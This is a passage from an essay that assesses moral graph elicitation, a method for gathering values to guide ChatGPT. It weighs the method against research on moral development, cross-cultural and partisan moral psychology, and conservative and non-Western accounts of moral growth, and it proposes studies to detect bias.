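Langbert's complaint does not apply to the moral graph. No professor placed Kantian ethics at the top, and participants could have placed obedience to God there if enough of them had seen the relevant stories and approved. Taylor's and Chang's theories still influenced how GPT-4 wrote the stories, but they don't specify which values should rank highest.

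A moral graph also doesn't force everyone onto a single ladder, as Kohlberg was accused of doing. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest et al., 2000) recounts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's time on a US commission on research with human subjects. Its 11 members could agree about particular cases but not about the abstract principles behind their judgments. A moral graph is better suited to this kind of agreement, since people can approve a move from one value to another in one context without accepting any general theory. It also ranks values instead of people, so it doesn't score anyone as immature.

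Simpson's objection about narrow samples applies more strongly to the trial than to Kohlberg. Researchers eventually tested his stages in dozens of countries, while the moral graph comes from one. Voting doesn't solve this problem, because it replaces the bias of the scale's designer with the bias of whoever takes part. If stage 5 is the official morality of the American Constitution, a majority of Americans might well choose it without an expert's help.

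The principles Snarey found missing from Kohlberg's scale could also be missed again. The kibbutz members and the Papuan leaders refused to treat the theft as a matter between Heinz and the druggist. A transition story follows one person, so it has no obvious room for a village's decision to change how it looks after its sick. If Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, it is unsurprising that people interviewed by a chatbot with instructions based on Taylor sound a little like Taylor.

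Kohlberg's scale is better supported than the moral graph in one respect, because he followed people for 20 years and could show that they moved through its stages in the order he described. Nobody has checked whether people move along the moral graph's arrows more often than against them. Researchers could do so by interviewing the same participants again after five or ten years. This wouldn't prove that the changes were for the better, but an arrow that hardly anyone follows in life would be suspect.

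### Emler's test with transition stories

Researchers could adapt Emler's role-playing experiment to upgrade judgments fairly cheaply by recruiting equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives and showing them the same stories, half of them reversed. Some people would answer as themselves, some as they think a committed conservative would, and some as they think a committed progressive would. Using separate groups would keep people from adjusting a second set of answers to contrast with their first. It would also help to adapt a check from the DIT by including a few stories in which the character's supposed insight is eloquent but empty. Readers who approve of those are probably responding to the writing.

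The results would need a different interpretation from Emler's. His results from right-wing students counted against the theory that low scorers had not yet developed the higher reasoning. Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim that people who vote no can't see the point, so their view would not be undermined if conservatives could imitate progressives. The relevant comparison is between the imitations and people's real answers.

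Suppose 65% of conservatives approve the move from discipline to curiosity when they answer as themselves, and 90% approve it when they answer as progressives. They would see curiosity as the more progressive value, but most would still think that a person who made the move became wiser, which would be good evidence for the arrow. If only 30% approved it as themselves and 90% still approved it as progressives, the arrow would depend on progressives' votes, and conservatives would have understood the progressive case well enough to reproduce it. Comparing only how the parties voted can't show whether people who said no misunderstood that case or understood it and rejected it.

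The same design would work between countries. Researchers could ask people in Lagos to judge the stories themselves and then guess how most Americans would answer. If they guessed accurately but gave different answers of their own, they would be much like Emler's right-wing students, who could identify the favored answer but didn't share it. It would then be hard to blame the disagreement on a misunderstanding of the story, which is the first thing Baumard and Sperber would want to rule out.

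## Fieldwork in India and the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity

Five years after Richard Shweder's critical review of Kohlberg, *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987) used interviews to compare moral judgments in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India, and Hyde Park, the secular neighborhood around the University of Chicago. The Indians came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, at opposite ends of the caste order, and the Americans from Jewish and Christian families. Both samples included adults and children aged five to thirteen.

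Everyone judged the same 39 incidents, many of them about food, clothing or family roles. People in both places condemned a father who promises his son a pen for doing well in an exam and then doesn't give him one. Other incidents divided them:

| Incident | Bhubaneswar | Hyde Park |
|---|---|---|
| A widow eats fish two or three times a week | Wrong | Acceptable |
| A 25-year-old son calls his father by his first name | Wrong | Acceptable |
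| A husband warns his wife not to go to the movies alone without telling him, and beats her when she does it again | Acceptable | Wrong |

Brahman children aged eight to ten thought the most serious of 39 breaches was an eldest son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father died. Most Americans wouldn't think of this as a moral question.

People in the two places also disagreed about what kind of rules these were. Summarizing the results in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) report that all the Indian groups treated the practices as obligations that apply to everyone and that no society can change, while the Americans saw some of them as local customs.

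A transition story about one of these practices would probably divide readers in the same way. Suppose a widow in Bhubaneswar stops following the restrictions on her diet and comes to value her own health and enjoyment. Readers in Hyde Park might well say she became wiser, while her neighbors might say she had forgotten what she owed her husband.

### How Shweder arrived at three ethics

In 1997 Shweder, Nancy Much, Manamohan Mahapatra and Lawrence Park returned to the Bhubaneswar interviews to study the reasons people had given. They coded the themes in those reasons, such as harm, duty and sin, and then used cluster analysis, which statistically groups items by how often they occur together. The themes formed three groups, which they called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, each based on a different idea of what a person is.

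- In the *ethics of autonomy*, a person is an individual with preferences, and morality protects people's freedom to pursue them. Its main concerns are harm, rights and justice. Someone who objects that the husband injured his wife and had no right to control her is using this ethic.
- In the *ethics of community*, a person holds a role in a larger group, and morality requires people to do what their roles demand. Its main concerns are duty, respect and obedience. A son who uses his father's first name ignores the difference between their positions.
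- In the *ethics of divinity*, a person is a spiritual being who should seek purity and avoid degradation. Another of the 39 incidents involves a woman who doesn't change her clothes between defecating and cooking. An American might worry about germs, but an orthodox Hindu could object to the pollution even if the clothes were perfectly clean.

Shweder thought that secular Western societies had developed the ethic of autonomy at great length and neglected those of community and divinity. People in Bhubaneswar used all three easily. The Hebrew Bible also makes much use of the ethic of divinity, including in Leviticus's rules about food, sex and menstruation, so the contrast isn't simply between India and the West.

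### Turiel's reply

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist in Kohlberg's tradition, doubted that Shweder had found much moral disagreement. In Turiel's theory, even young children distinguish morality, which concerns harm, rights and justice, from convention. They say that hitting is wrong in every country, even if adults allow it, but that not wearing a uniform is wrong only at a school that requires one.

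Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig answered Shweder in 1987 with the example of the widow. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so they expect a widow who eats it to act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it is wrong to insult a spouse, but they don't believe that fish has this effect or that a dead husband can be insulted. If Turiel is right, both groups share a morality and differ in their factual beliefs about fish and the dead.

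Many disagreements about upgrades could be like this. A father who votes against the move from discipline to curiosity may care about the same things as the other readers, but think that a boy who follows his interests will fail his exams. Counting his vote as evidence of a different idea of wisdom would be a mistake.

Turiel also argued that a society's dominant view can conceal dissent. He and a colleague studied Druze families in northern Israel and found that many wives and daughters considered the men's power over them unfair. Shweder did interview women and people from the lowest castes, and they broadly shared the Brahmans' judgments. But a widow may not tell an interviewer everything she thinks about widows' duties.

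### Harmless but offensive acts

Haidt and colleagues designed their 1993 study to deal with Turiel's objection. They needed acts that would offend people in both Brazil and the United States without hurting anyone, and wrote five stories:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and uses the rags to clean her bathroom.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but is too busy to do it.
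- A family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately where nobody can see them.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it (the children didn't hear this one).

The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre, a more prosperous city in the south. In each city they chose 60 adults and 60 children aged 10 to 12, half of them from richer backgrounds and half from poorer ones. The richer adults were university students.

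After each story, interviewers asked whether the act had hurt anyone and whether seeing it would bother the participant. To find out whether participants were making a moral judgment, they asked whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether one had a bad custom. Anyone who said yes was treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just against local custom.

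| Adults | Wrong everywhere, all answers | Wrong everywhere, harmless and bothersome only | Reasons based on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 70% | 76% | 15% |
| Recife, students | 26% | 33% | 37% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 64% | 79% | 23% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 29% | 28% | 39% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63% | 60% | 16% |
| Philadelphia, students | 14% | 10% | 59% |

The second column of figures answers Turiel's argument. It includes only cases where participants said that nobody was hurt but that seeing the act would bother them. If morality were only about harm, these figures should be close to zero. Among poorer adults, they were at least 60% in every city.

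The beliefs about harm that people could state therefore don't explain the differences, though unstated ones might. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported in 2014 that people tend to sense a victim in supposedly harmless wrongs, especially when they have to answer quickly. Haidt and colleagues had already suggested that people can also condemn an act first and then look for harm to justify it. One child, for example, hesitantly said that the flag might clog the drain. The study can't establish whether people usually see harm or condemn the act first, but it makes it much harder to attribute the whole disagreement to different factual beliefs.

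People in Philadelphia were more bothered by the stories than the Brazilians were, so indifference doesn't explain why the students were more permissive. The Philadelphia students rarely judged an act wrong because it disgusted them. Among the students and the richer Philadelphia children, moral judgments depended more closely on whether people saw harm than on whether the act bothered them. In almost all the other groups, being bothered was the better predictor.

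### Class as well as country

Haidt and colleagues had expected class to matter, but were surprised by how much it did. Within each city, poorer adults were 35 to 49 percentage points more likely than students to call the acts wrong everywhere. The figures for poorer adults differed by only seven points between cities. Students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like their own poorer neighbors. Country had a stronger effect among children than among adults, and children condemned the acts more often.

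In Philadelphia, the richer participants were all white and the poorer ones all Black, so nobody can separate class from race there. But everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white, and the gap between the classes was still large. The richer adults also had a university education, which may explain the gap among adults.

*Moral reasoning among children in India* found a similar class difference among 144 children and young adolescents. Those from richer families used the ethics of autonomy more than those from poorer ones. Older children used the ethics of community more than younger ones did, drawing on a wide range of Indian ideas about duty. This suggests that growing up in India can involve learning more about one's duties, which is the opposite of the upgrades that critics complain about. But the study compared children of different ages, so it doesn't show how any individual child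 changed.

These results make the American trial's sampling more important. Klingefjord and colleagues did not balance their participants by income, and people who take paid studies online are often better educated than their neighbors. If such people rely more on autonomy, some of what looks like an American upgrade direction could be specific to educated Americans. A foreign trial could have the same problem. If a team recruited English-speaking graduates in Lagos and found that they agreed with the Americans, the result would mostly be evidence of agreement among graduates, not between Nigerians and Americans in general.

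### The 19-country questionnaire

More recently, Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues compared many more countries in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). Instead of stories, they used a questionnaire they had developed, the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 36 items, which Münker used to test language models, measure concern for care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. Very roughly, care, equality and proportionality belong to the ethics of autonomy, while loyalty and authority belong to the ethics of community, and purity to the ethics of divinity.

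In the main comparison, 3,902 people in 19 countries, including Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, answered the questions. Purity varied most across cultures. One purity item is about whether people should treat the human body like a temple that houses something sacred.

If the questionnaire items mean much the same everywhere, cards based on purity or sanctity are the most likely to do better or worse abroad than they did in the United States. They may also divide Americans, since conservatives tend to score higher on purity than liberals. But the questionnaire measures how strongly people hold each concern, and someone can care a great deal about both purity and freedom. That person's scores don't show whether they would say a woman who gave up one for the other had become wiser.

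### Counting moves between ethics

Researchers could use Shweder's categories to check whether a moral graph leans toward autonomy. Two or more coders would assign each card to an ethic without knowing which cards participants had judged wiser, then count how many edges lead from one ethic to another in each direction. The Meaning Alignment Institute released open data on participants' contributions with its first graph, so someone could try this without running a new trial.

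The count needs a baseline because if most participants submit autonomy cards, most winning cards will probably be autonomy cards, even if readers have no preference between the ethics. To calculate the baseline, suppose the software picked both ends of each edge at random from the submitted cards. If *a* is the share of autonomy cards and *c* the share of community cards, the expected share of moves from community to autonomy is *c* × *a*, and the expected share from autonomy to community is the same. So a lopsided mix of cards can produce many autonomy winners, but it can't by itself make moves into autonomy more common than moves out of it.

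In a hypothetical example, participants submit 100 different cards, of which 60 belong to autonomy, 30 to community and 10 to divinity. The graph has 100 edges.

| Type of move (all figures invented) | Expected by chance | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Community or divinity → autonomy | 24 | 32 |
| Autonomy → community or divinity | 24 | 10 |
| Community → divinity | 3 | 2 |
| Divinity → community | 3 | 4 |
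| Both cards in the same ethic | 46 | 52 |

Suppose 40 of the 52 moves within a single ethic are within autonomy. Then 72 of the 100 edges end at an autonomy card, but this is weak evidence because chance alone would produce about 60. Moves into autonomy outnumber moves out of it by 32 to 10, which is better evidence. If each of those 42 moves had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries. That somewhat overstates the certainty because the edges aren't independent, since one popular autonomy card could be the winner in a dozen of them.

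Even a clear lean toward autonomy wouldn't show that the readers caused it, because GPT-4 selects the pairs and writes each story in one direction. Suppose it had written 40 stories that led into autonomy and 12 that led out, and readers had approved 32 of the first group (80%) and 10 of the second (83%). They would have shown no preference for autonomy. A better baseline is the set of stories that readers saw, including the ones they rejected. To calculate it, a researcher would need the votes on failed stories as well as the finished graph.

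Another weakness of using the submitted cards as a baseline is that they come after the interviews. The devout participant began with a command from God and ended with a card about helping users follow their own beliefs. If this happened often, much of the movement toward autonomy would occur before the coders started counting. They should also code participants' first messages and count the change from message to card as another move.

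A preference for autonomy could also come from the question. Participants were deciding what ChatGPT should consider when it advises a stranger, and many people who believe strongly in duty might still want a chatbot to leave the decision to the user. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person, and give therapy as an example. To separate the effect of the question from people's own values, researchers could ask some participants the same questions about advice from an aunt or a priest.

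### "Informed Autonomy" and other winners

Of the winning cards, critics would be most likely to cite "Informed Autonomy". It was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, though most of those participants expressed other values.

Judging by its title, the card belongs to the ethics of autonomy. There is still some reason to take it seriously, because it came from women who have faced this decision and may know better than others what helps. But whether the upgrade was a move toward autonomy also depends on the losing card. If "Informed Autonomy" beat a card about deferring to one's parents, the move was from community to autonomy. If it beat a card about letting the user choose without any information, both cards were in autonomy, and the upgrade does not add to the lean toward autonomy.

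The move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" is a poor example of a move toward autonomy. The curiosity card is about helping people pursue their passions, which fits autonomy fairly well. But the goal of the discipline card is a sense of achievement, not duty or obedience, so a coder following the rules of Haidt and colleagues would probably put that card in autonomy too or leave it uncoded, even though it sounds like community. The upgrade that looks most like a move away from traditional values therefore might not count as a move between ethics.

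"Religious Adherence" is easier to place. Most coders would choose divinity because it is about religious principles and the consequences of breaking them, although its mention of loyalty also suggests community. "Faith-anchored personal growth", which beat it, includes both a relationship with one's faith and the importance of personal conscience, so coders could reasonably disagree about whether the move is from divinity to autonomy or within divinity.

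Three cards are too few to establish a trend, however they are coded. In the invented graph, where 60% of the cards belong to autonomy, three cards drawn at random would all be autonomy cards about 22% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues also chose these three deliberately, to illustrate expertise, moral learning and the softening of ideology, and critics return to them because they look so American.

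The difficulty with the religious cards would come up often, because people's reasons regularly combine more than one of the ethics. In Bhubaneswar, people think the widow who eats fish neglects a wife's duty, endangers her purity and wrongs her husband's spirit. Haidt and colleagues had the same problem with the son who broke his promise to his dying mother. Many participants said only that he had broken his promise. That could mean he had violated an agreement (autonomy) or failed in his duty to his family (community), or it could just repeat a rule people learn as children, so the researchers left such answers uncoded.

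They also assigned each answer to a single category and counted any mention of harm as autonomy. This was fair to Turiel, whose theory they were testing, but on a moral graph it would inflate autonomy, since almost any card might mention someone's distress. A better rule would let coders divide a card between ethics. If "Faith-anchored personal growth" is half divinity and half autonomy, the edge to it from "Religious Adherence" counts as half a move into autonomy. Researchers could count both ways, with divided cards and with one ethic per card. If the lean appears under only one rule, it probably comes from the coding.

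## Whether liberals and conservatives see the same changes as improvement

We could check whether the upgrades in the American trial lean left or right by comparing how Republicans and Democrats voted on each story, but nobody has published that comparison. Psychologists have made a similar comparison in experiments where liberals and conservatives read about a stranger who had changed and judged whether the change showed who that person really was.

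### Changes that reveal the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the *true self*, a person's deepest, most essential part. They suspected that people take the true self to be good. In their first experiment, 130 people read about characters who had changed for better or worse. One character, for example, had gone from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to attribute a change to the true self if it was an improvement.

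A second experiment, with 201 people, used eight changes that liberals and conservatives were likely to see differently. Four went in a conservative direction: from gay to heterosexual, unpatriotic to patriotic, atheist to religious, and promiscuous to monogamous. The other four went in a liberal direction: someone who denied global warming came to support the environment, a sexist became egalitarian, a greedy person became generous, and someone who vandalized abortion clinics stopped. Participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always called them to the new way of life.

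Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. The averages for the political changes, on a nine-point scale, were:

| Who judged | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

In every story, participants had to imagine someone different from them in almost every way, but they still tended to find their own values at that person's core. The difference between liberals and conservatives was small in Newman and colleagues' 2014 study and much larger in Lee and Feldman's replication. One reason may be that Newman and colleagues made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while Lee and Feldman also let people call themselves independent.

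Liberals and conservatives disagreed much more about the conservative changes (a gap of 1.74 points) than about the liberal ones (0.54). A procedure that kept only the changes both sides accepted would therefore keep more of the liberal ones. But this may depend on the examples chosen. Hardly any conservative objects to generosity, and participants rated that change the least liberal of the four. Many liberals, however, are offended by the suggestion that a gay person has become heterosexual by discovering his true nature.

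Judging that a change reveals someone's true self differs from judging that it makes them wiser. A reader could think that greed is a man's real nature and that he became wiser by learning to control it. But both judgments involve evaluating a change in a stranger, and people who rely on their own values for one probably do so for the other.

The experiments also bear on whether Americans equate the real person with inner feeling, as critics of expressive individualism say. In one case, which Newman and colleagues also used, a man believes homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to choose the desire as his true self, and conservatives the belief. If everyone equated the true self with feeling, they would all have chosen the desire.

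### The same tendency in four countries

The first experiment in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 2018) took place in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Participants first completed twenty sentences beginning with "I am". As expected, the Americans described themselves less in terms of relationships and groups than the others did. But people in all four countries attributed improvements to the true self more than deteriorations, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly between countries.

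The Americans attributed an average of 2.51 out of four improvements to the true self, compared with 1.68 for participants in Colombia. The participants outside the United States came from universities, so they are a poor guide to their countries as a whole.

In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online debate, a critic complained that the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures is too vague for many anthropologists to take seriously. The psychologist Nina Strohminger replied that she and her co-authors claimed only that the idea of a true self is robust across several cultures, including some with very different ideas of the self.

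Even if she is right, this kind of agreement is weak evidence against relativism. De Freitas and colleagues used changes that nearly everyone evaluates the same way, such as giving up terrorism, and left out political ones. People everywhere could tend to believe that what they value lies deep inside other people, and still value different things. Each society's judgments would then be coherent, but some would contradict those of its neighbors, as relativists expect.

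### What the trial reported by party

The Meaning Alignment Institute reported that Republicans and Democrats finished the interviews with slightly different values, but that a Republican and a Democrat often accepted the same third value as wiser. Republicans endorsed the cards somewhat more strongly than Democrats. They were also more likely to say the process had clarified what mattered to them, and more willing to trust it to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for the other participants.

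However, the Meaning Alignment Institute described these party differences without giving figures, and its evidence for agreement on third values is weaker than it sounds. It searched the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values and both had voted that a third was wiser than their own. Each case requires only one person from each party, so about 1,500 votes could produce many cases even if most Republicans had rejected the third value.

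Neither the Institute nor Klingefjord and colleagues published the share of each party that approved each edge, or compared the parties on upgrades that lead in different directions. An overall majority can hide disagreement between the parties. If five Republicans and ten other people read a story, and all the Republicans say no while all the others say yes, two thirds of the readers have approved the edge. The rule in the 2024 paper would have kept this edge. The stricter October rules would probably have removed it if the Republicans had said that the character became less wise.

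The Meaning Alignment Institute should be able to make the comparison, since it linked each voter's party to their votes in its own search. An outsider could do the same if the Institute's open data include each voter's party and the votes on stories that failed.

Five Republicans per story are too few to estimate Republican approval of a single edge, so a researcher would have to group the stories by direction. Thirty stories that lead away from duty or obedience would provide about 150 Republican votes, enough to estimate Republican approval to within about eight percentage points. That estimate still might not represent Republicans in general, because the software chose stories close to each reader's own value. The Republicans who judged a religious story may have been more religious than other Republicans.

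### Three explanations for the agreement

If the comparison showed that the parties agreed on most edges, that could be because they share values. The Meaning Alignment Institute prefers this explanation and thinks slogans hide how much people have in common.

The method might also have tilted the comparison earlier, by "filtering out ideological slogans", as Edelman and colleagues describe it. If this filter removes something essential from conservative convictions more often than from liberal ones, Republicans will be voting on weakened versions of their values and may sincerely prefer the alternatives. The method had already removed God's authority from the devout participant's card, for example, before anyone compared it with another.

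The interview itself might also not be politically neutral, because it asks people to spend a quarter of an hour analyzing how they choose. According to The Righteous Mind, the website for Jonathan Haidt's book, people asked to think analytically before reading about issues such as welfare and drug sentencing were more likely to support the liberal side, while those asked to think intuitively were more likely to support the conservative side. Psychologists have had trouble replicating many findings about such brief prompts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

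Or readers may have deferred to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their instructions so that the stories would imply a gain in wisdom, and a reader with no strong opinion might accept the implication. Emler's right-wing students could tell which answers a radical would give, so Republicans could probably also tell which answer a story suggested.

Two experiments together could distinguish these explanations. One is to reverse half the stories. The other is to have people from each party write their own side's cards without the chatbot, and then use those cards in stories told in both directions.

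| Why the parties agreed | Original cards, stories told both ways | Cards each side wrote itself, stories told both ways |
|---|---|---|
| They share values | Both parties approve the same direction and reject the reverse | They still do |
| Something tilted the comparison before the vote | Both parties approve the same direction and reject the reverse | The parties split |
| They deferred to the story | Both parties approve both directions | Both parties approve both directions |

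The answer could differ between edges. It would also help to show some readers the two cards without a story, which would be closer to the true-self experiments. The descriptions in those experiments said only what a person used to do and what they do now, and liberals and conservatives disagreed.

The trial may have produced more agreement partly because its comparisons were less political. None of its published upgrades is as divisive as an atheist becoming religious, and "Inspiring Discipline" is not an especially Republican card. If GPT-4 rarely paired a strongly conservative value with a strongly liberal one, participants had few chances to disagree.

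### How different are liberal and conservative morals?

The best-known reason to expect disagreement comes from Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek, who reported in 2009 that liberals base their moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity more equally. They found this pattern when people rated how relevant each concern was, judged statements and scenarios, and considered breaking taboos for money. It also appeared in the vocabulary of sermons.

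If that is right, liberals and conservatives should disagree about whether moving away from authority or loyalty is an upgrade. But later researchers have questioned how large the difference is. Many of these comparisons rely on the moral foundations questionnaire, which uses abstractions such as respect for authority. One person may imagine a child being rude to a parent, and another a soldier disobeying an order. When British and American respondents in an experiment judged which of two specific wrongs was worse, even those at opposite political extremes ranked the wrongs in a similar order. They agreed much less when they compared items from the questionnaire.

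In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) had 100 experts assess how 40 influential figures had affected each of the five moral foundations. The researchers then compared how liberals and conservatives judged such figures, starting with 177 American professors, and concluded that both groups relied on common foundations.

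Another problem is that comparing two groups' average scores on the questionnaire requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. Attempts to show this for the original questionnaire have mostly failed, according to *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology. The notes conclude that we don't know whether liberals' and conservatives' moral profiles are different or the same.

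This criticism mostly supports Klingefjord and colleagues, because transition stories are about particular people in particular situations, and liberals and conservatives seem to agree more about such cases. It also fits their view that abstract statements exaggerate disagreement.

However, if Graham, Haidt and Nosek are even partly right, agreement between the parties could itself tilt the upgrades in a liberal direction. Suppose liberals approve only moves toward care and fairness, while conservatives approve moves toward any of the five foundations. Then no distinctively conservative move can gain both sides' approval, even if everyone votes sincerely and the stories are fair. A Republican could agree with every arrow in the resulting graph and still think it leaves out much of morality.

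### Knowledge that nobody can state

Many conservatives would object even to a graph that Republicans and Democrats approved equally, because both groups can vote only on what somebody has managed to put into words.

Edmund Burke made the classic version of this argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. A custom that has lasted many generations reflects experience with problems that no single generation saw in full. People who follow it benefit from that experience without knowing what it was, much as someone can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

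The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott explained why the knowledge is so hard to write down. In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), he distinguishes technical knowledge, which fits in a book, from practical knowledge, which people learn only by doing something alongside those who already can. A recipe is of little use to someone who has never cooked. In "The Tower of Babel" (1948), he argues that people also learn to behave well mostly by living among others who do, the way they learn their native language. A society that keeps asking people to justify their conduct by ideals may teach them to defend their ideals well while their habits weaken.

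G. K. Chesterton drew the practical conclusion in *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer won't let him until he can explain why somebody put it there.

A man might visit his widowed grandmother every Sunday because his family always has. The fixed day also lets the family notice if she stops eating properly, though nobody has ever needed to say so. If he later decides to visit only when he can give her his full attention, the visits become warmer, but the family loses that regular check. GPT-4 could easily describe the change as a gain in wisdom. His original card would say something about keeping up a family tradition, and most readers would prefer the card about being fully present.

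This is a serious problem for moral graph elicitation, because a values card lists what a person can report paying attention to. Someone who acts well from habit may have little to report, and a reader who compares her thin card with a fuller one will reasonably conclude that the fuller one covers everything. The story also usually ends soon after the change, when the character feels the benefit, while the harm may take years to appear and fall on someone else.

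GPT-4's first question, what both values are really about, resembles Chesterton's test, except that the reformer answers it. GPT-4 has to identify the old value's purpose in a sentence while explaining why someone no longer needs that value.

Conservatives can object to the method without believing that every custom is wise. They only need to show that it discards useful practices that people can't explain more often than it keeps useless ones that people can explain well.

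### What custom can hide

Opponents of this argument have long replied that custom also protects injustice. Thomas Paine said of Burke's sympathy for the French court, "He pities the plumage, but forgets the dying bird." In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that power tends to seem natural to the people who have it. A husband who benefits from his wife's obedience has no incentive to justify it, and she may have no safe way to question it, so asking him for a reason is often the first thing that helps her.

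A custom's age is also weak evidence that it's good for the people who live under it. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because it served slaveholders, who had the power to maintain it. And if nobody can say what a custom is for, people can appeal to hidden wisdom to defend it just as easily when it's cruel.

Conservatives have a partial answer, because people can test knowledge that nobody can state by comparing what happened to families or towns that gave up a practice with what happened to similar ones that kept it. A moral graph could use a little of this evidence if its builders interviewed people who left a practice and later returned to it. These people have lived both ways, and some will have learned what the practice was for.

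Defenders of the method can also say that a card could lead ChatGPT to respect an elder's knowledge without containing that knowledge. The card could have it look for moments when an experienced person disagrees with the user and can't fully explain why, or for people who have already lived through the same decision. Some participants in the trial offered values like this, such as helping the girl find people with more life experience.

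But the Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that, for one such value, participants agreed that helping people find mentors or explore different options was better than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They then agreed that helping people think critically about those viewpoints and apply their own critiques was better still. Both this change and the upgrade from following one's intuition to engaging with one's confusion lead toward explicit reasoning, as the conservative argument predicts.

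The Institute chose these examples, so they may not be typical. They also concern a chatbot, so Burke's followers could approve of both without changing their view of how people should live. A grandmother's advice deserves trust partly because she has known the girl for years and will still be there afterward. ChatGPT has neither advantage, so a conservative might prefer that it help the girl think and leave the rest to her family.

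## Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic and African accounts of moral growth

A conservative who would leave a girl's moral education to her family holds a view also found in much older traditions. Confucian, Buddhist, Muslim and African thinkers have described how people become better, and most of them never encountered therapeutic culture. If their descriptions agree with the American participants' judgments, those judgments are less likely to reflect only one society's idea of wisdom.

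Each row of the table simplifies a tradition whose members disagree. The last row covers only the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, because one row can't summarize the moral thought of a whole continent.

| Account | Where people start | Where they should end up | Who or what guides them | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | With raw impulses, good or bad | Wanting what is right without effort | Parents, teachers and ritual | Someone who watches their conduct closely |
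| Buddhist | In ignorance and craving | Free of craving and of attachment to a self | The Buddha's teaching and fellow practitioners | A wise person who has lived with them |
| Islamic | With a sound nature that upbringing can spoil | With a soul at peace with God | Revelation, parents and teachers | A discerning teacher or an honest friend, and finally God |
| African (Menkiti) | Human, but not yet fully a person | As a full person, and later an ancestor | Elders and shared rituals | The community |

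### The Analects, and Mencius against Xunzi

The *Analects* is a collection of sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his disciples that his followers assembled over two or three centuries. In one famous passage, Confucius says he set his heart on learning at fifteen, took his stand at thirty, was free of confusion at forty, knew what Heaven commanded at fifty, and listened to it willingly at sixty. At seventy, he says, "I follow the desires of my heart and do not overstep the bounds." Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, thinks the passage is probably a later addition, which would make it his followers' picture of him rather than his own recollection.

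At the last step, Confucius does what he wants, but his desires have come to fit the bounds after decades of study and of *li*, the ritual forms that covered everything from sacrifices to daily etiquette. This makes the account different from a story about self-expression. His disciple Master You says that understanding harmony isn't enough to act in harmony, and that people also have to regulate their conduct by *li*.

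Confucius also explains how he recognized progress in others. His student Yan Hui agreed with him all day and seemed stupid, but Confucius saw from his later behavior that he had understood. He advises anyone judging a person to examine the means he uses, the sources of his conduct and what gives him comfort. By contrast, participants in the American trial had only two values cards and a paragraph about a stranger.

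Later Confucians disagreed about how much of this growth comes from within. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, thought that everyone has "sprouts" of virtue. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm before thinking of a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* describes how he tried to make one of these sprouts grow in a king who had spared a frightened ox on its way to slaughter. Mencius urged the king to notice that his subjects were suffering too, from his wars and taxes, and to extend the same compassion to them.

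In the following century, Xunzi thought that people who follow their inborn desires end up fighting and robbing one another. He called any goodness people have "artifice", meaning habits they acquire through deliberate effort, with help from teachers and ritual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, he thought rituals also helped people handle their emotions. The three-year mourning period for a parent, for example, gives people a way to express grief that might otherwise overwhelm them.

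Mencius and Xunzi were closer than they may seem, since both thought that anyone could become good and they meant different things by "human nature". Mencius warned that well-fed people without instruction come close to being animals. In *Human Nature in the Ethics of Mengzi and Xunzi*, Wong (2025) adds that Mencius recognized some inborn tendencies that get in the way of virtue and Xunzi recognized some that help. In *Human Nature and Moral Education in Mencius, Xunzi, Hobbes, and Rousseau*, Schwitzgebel (2006) proposes reading disputes about human nature largely as disagreements about how to educate people.

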